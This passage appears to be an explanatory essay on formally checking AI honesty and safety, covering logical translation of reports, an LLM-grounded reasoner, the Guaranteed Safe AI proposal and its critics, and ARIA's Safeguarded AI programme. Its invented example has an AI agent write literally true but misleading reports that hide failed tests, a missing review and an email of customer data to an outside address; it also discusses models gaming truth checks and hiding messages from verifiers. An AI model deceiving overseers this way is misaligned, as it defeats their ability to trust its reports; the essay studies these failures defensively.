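Some notations also lose part of a sentence's literal meaning. AMR's guidelines treat "No one ate" and "Every person failed to eat" as paraphrases, although "failed" suggests that people tried to eat or should have. The English Resource Grammar gives them different representations. Bender and colleagues prefer keeping the distinction because nobody knows in advance which details an application will need.

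### True replies that mislead

In an invented case, an AI agent prepares a software launch and reports to its manager. According to the company's records, all ten tests failed and nobody carried out a security review. A contract arrived with a summary, and the lawyer approved only the summary. The agent emailed the customer list to the sales team and to an outside address. A truthfulness rule requires the records to entail every statement in the report.

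```
"Some of the tests failed."
   ∃x ( Test(x) ∧ Failed(x) )

"The security review didn't find any problems."
   ¬∃x ∃y ( Review(x) ∧ Problem(y) ∧ Found(x, y) )

"The contract came with a summary. The lawyer has approved it."
   CameWith(contract, summary) ∧ Approved(lawyer, summary)

"I emailed the customer list to the sales team."
   Emailed(agent, list, sales)
```

Each formula matches a permitted reading, and the records entail all four, so the report passes. But the manager will probably conclude, falsely, that some tests passed, that a review took place, that the lawyer approved the contract and that the list stayed inside the company.

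The sentence about the tests misleads through an implicature, which is something a listener infers from the speaker's choice of words. An agent that knew all the tests had failed would normally say "all", so "some" suggests "not all". A translator can't simply add "not all" to the formula, because a speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some of the tests failed, in fact all of them."

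The sentence about the review has a presupposition, something that it takes for granted. "The review found problems" and "The review didn't find any problems" both suggest that there was a review. The formula above is true because there wasn't one. A different reading makes the review part of the claim:

```
∃x ( Review(x) ∧ ¬∃y ( Problem(y) ∧ Found(x, y) ) )
```

The records contradict this formula, so a checker that tests every permitted reading would get two different verdicts and abstain. The same method works for the pronoun, since "it" could also refer to the lawyer's approval of the contract. However, the checker has to look at both sentences together. Translating each sentence separately helps stop a model from tailoring its premises, but would leave "it" with nothing to refer to.

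Testing readings doesn't help with the omitted email, because the sentence is true on its only reading. The company can instead require the report to name everyone who received the list:

```
∀x ( Emailed(agent, list, x) → Mentioned(report, x) )
```

This rule catches the omission only because somebody thought of recipients in advance. A rule requiring the agent to mention everything would make its reports useless.

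A more general approach would be to give the report, but not the records, to another language model, have it list what the report implies, and check that list too. The list might well include "some tests passed" and "there was a security review", and the solver would reject both. The check would then depend on that model drawing the inferences a human reader would.

Misleading wording could become more common if developers train a model to pass the check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop tracking it when a system optimizes for the measure. The same can happen when literal truth is used as a measure of honesty. Most true reports are also honest, but rewarding a model only for literal truth does not discourage it from producing the four sentences above.

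### What connects a predicate to the world

The other gap is between formulas and the things they are about. Consider a shop's rule that certified products are safe:

```
Rule         ∀x ( Certified(x) → Safe(x) )
Fact         Certified(heater)
Conclusion   Safe(heater)
```

The conclusion would still follow if we replaced "Safe" with "Purple" throughout, because a solver uses only the pattern of the symbols. The connection between a symbol and what it stands for, called grounding, has to come from elsewhere. For Hours(t) = 30 in the refund example, it comes from the times in a booking system. For Safe(heater), it comes only from the certificate, so if the certifier never tested for overheating, the proof doesn't show that the heater won't overheat.

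Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" is fine for most people but dangerous for some, so whether it is harmful depends on facts about the reader that the sentence doesn't contain. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking it would then require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. Dalrymple and colleagues see similar problems with a rule that an AI system must never lie. The word "harmful" is also vague, like "reasonable notice" in the meeting-room policy.

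One option they list is to write the rule in logic and let a neural network decide whether the difficult predicates apply. The solver then handles Harmful(x) correctly, but the network's errors enter the check as false premises.

### When a language model supplies the facts

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner that gets its basic facts from a language model. For a statement such as Nonaddictive(valium), the reasoner asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it.

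| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | conflicting evidence |
| no | no | too little evidence |

The reasoner stores the majority answer from repeated samples so that it can't change during a proof. Because models often give conflicting answers, it uses a paraconsistent logic. A contradiction about Valium then doesn't affect conclusions about ibuprofen, as it would in ordinary logic, where contradictory premises entail everything.

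Allen and colleagues prove that their system of reasoning remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the facts. Soundness means that everything the system derives follows from the premises, and completeness means that it can derive everything that follows. The model's stored answers are one way of assigning truth values to statements, and the system was already sound and complete for every such assignment, so the theorems would also hold if the answers came from stored coin tosses. They state that the theorems don't cover the quality of the answers, which they measure separately.

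They gave six models 400 claims from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 400 from SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half of the claims in each set were true. The score is macro F1, which averages performance on true and false claims. Guessing would score about 0.5. The last column shows the share of claims on which the two-question method reached a definite verdict.

| Claims and models | One true-or-false question | Verify and refute | Definite verdicts |
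|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

Asking two questions raised the scores by about 0.06 on average, but the comparison favours that method because its score excludes the claims on which it abstained. The method also used about twice as many tokens. If the best score, 0.736, means that about 74% of the definite verdicts were right, and errors are independent, a conclusion that rests on three such facts would have all three right only about 40% of the time.

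How reliable the facts are also depends on which model supplies them. On SimpleQA, the GPT models both verified and refuted the same claim in 59% of cases on average, compared with about 20% for the Claude models. The newest of the six models date from 2025 and the questions are meant to be hard, so current models would probably do better on everyday facts.

Such a system can flag a false conclusion that a solver would accept because it follows from the rules. For a test on medication safety, Allen and colleagues wrote 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, and made some of the rules false on purpose. From the false rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the reasoner validly concluded that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o refuted the conclusion, and the system recorded a conflict. Of the 712 statements the system derived, 92 conflicted with GPT-4o's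 answers, including one for each of 25 opioids that a false rule had classed as non-addictive.

A solver working from the rules alone would not have found these errors. A company could check its own policy model in the same way, by asking a language model about the conclusions the rules lead to. However, the planted errors were well known, so the test is weak evidence that the method would catch subtle mistakes.

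The method also depends on the names of the symbols, because the language model takes the formula itself as input. It can evaluate Addictive(valium) but not Addictive(compound7). Renaming a drug doesn't change a solver's result, but it can remove the formula's only connection to the drug.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what AI systems do to the world. They argue that testing can't provide them, because testers may miss serious failures, especially when attackers are looking for weaknesses. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

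One proposal for checking AI systems has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Checking outcomes differs from checking outputs mainly in that it requires a world model. To check the rule "The reply must agree with the refund policy", a checker compares one text with another and needs no theory of how the customer will react. The rule "No customer may lose money because of the reply" is about an outcome, so proving that it holds requires a model of what customers do. A rule against misleading people is also about an outcome, because it depends on what the reader ends up believing.

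Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. Several systems described earlier fall roughly in the middle of this scale.

| Level | Kind of specification | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Google's semantic governance policies |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A refund limit in Cedar |
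| 4 | Logic with neural networks for some concepts | Allen and colleagues' reasoner |
| 5 | Rules that AI drafts and people audit | AWS Greenlight |

Any guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small error rates add up over many steps, as with Garman's unreliable agent, so a guarantee for a single reply is much stronger than one for a long task.

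### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) starts from software engineers' usual warning that a proof covers only a model of the system. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

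Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, agrees that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). For example, it can give an upper limit for a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. A separate monitor can compare the real system with the model and switch to a safer backup if they diverge.

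Checking a reply against a policy largely avoids the problem of modelling physics, since both are texts. But Andrew Dickson's point still applies to any predicate with weak grounding, such as Safe(heater). Ammann's idea of using limits also helps here. For example, translating "the next day" as 0 to 48 hours leads to some abstentions but doesn't exclude the truth.

In the same exchange, Ammann answers part of Andrew Dickson's objection that a full simulation of a human body would need measurements nobody can make. Google researchers' map of one millionth of a brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann says a guarantee needn't predict everything that happens in a body. To show that a virus can't infect people, it could be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a strict checker rejects some good replies.

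Andrew Dickson's strongest argument against a check on honesty concerns misinformation. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, so can't know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Ammann doesn't dispute this, and says in the post that guaranteed safety isn't a promising approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains.

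So neither side expects a proof that a chatbot will never mislead anyone. That is a good reason not to advertise a passed check as proof of honesty, but the narrower check still works. A solver can show that a refund promise contradicts the policy without information about who will read the promise.

Ammann also proposes a way to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its solutions. If a verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Ammann doesn't apply this to chatbots, but a company could do something similar by having an ordinary program write the final reply from the formula with a fixed template. For example, the reply would be "Tests failed: 10 of 10" rather than a misleading "Some tests failed." The replies would be stiff, and the method works only for questions whose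 answers the company has planned for.

Andrew Dickson doubts that AI will help with modelling in time. He accepts that it can help prove theorems, but argues that human experts have spent decades on the underlying science and AI systems of human ability would not quickly overcome the remaining problems. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them while people keep control. This has already begun for company policies, where language models draft rules for Amazon's checker. Company policies are far easier to model than biology, and the drafts still contain errors that people have to find.

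His last objection is that a customer who receives a proof that a company's chatbot is safe can't tell whether that chatbot is the one answering them. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Checking a single output requires less, because the customer already has the reply. If the company also supplied the formulas, the policy and the certificate, the customer could repeat the check without knowing anything about the model that wrote the reply.

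In a comment under the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He complains that supporters defend its feasibility by limiting it to closed, well-understood domains, but defend its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. The same complaint would apply to using success with refund policies as evidence that a solver could catch a deliberately deceptive model. Another commenter considers "vaporware" unfair because the proposal was less than a year old.

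Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies that the aim is to put a "gatekeeper" between a complex AI system and the world. The system can reason in any way, but the gatekeeper lets its solution through only if the system supplies a valid proof that the solution meets the specification. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could be a list of sequences that a safety board has approved, so nobody has to prove which sequences are harmless. Greenlight uses a similar arrangement for tool calls but doesn't require a proof from the agent. An approved list removes much of the difficulty with a predicate like Safe(x), because people decide in advance what it covers, but nobody can list every acceptable sentence in advance.

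### A turn towards software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme had planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple cancelled this part in November 2025 because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

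The programme now puts more effort into the tools themselves. They were originally meant for controlling physical systems, but ARIA wants to extend them to software, hardware, groups of AI agents and "more informal knowledge". Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has sharpened its focus on tools and cybersecurity, and Ammann has taken over as programme director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

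ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress rather than to the critics, but the change moves the programme towards work the critics support. Andrew Dickson recommends continuing to verify code, and Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety research. It is also much easier to prove things about a firewall than about a conversation, because a firewall's specification can define which connections and data formats to allow without covering whether the people at either end are telling each other the truth.
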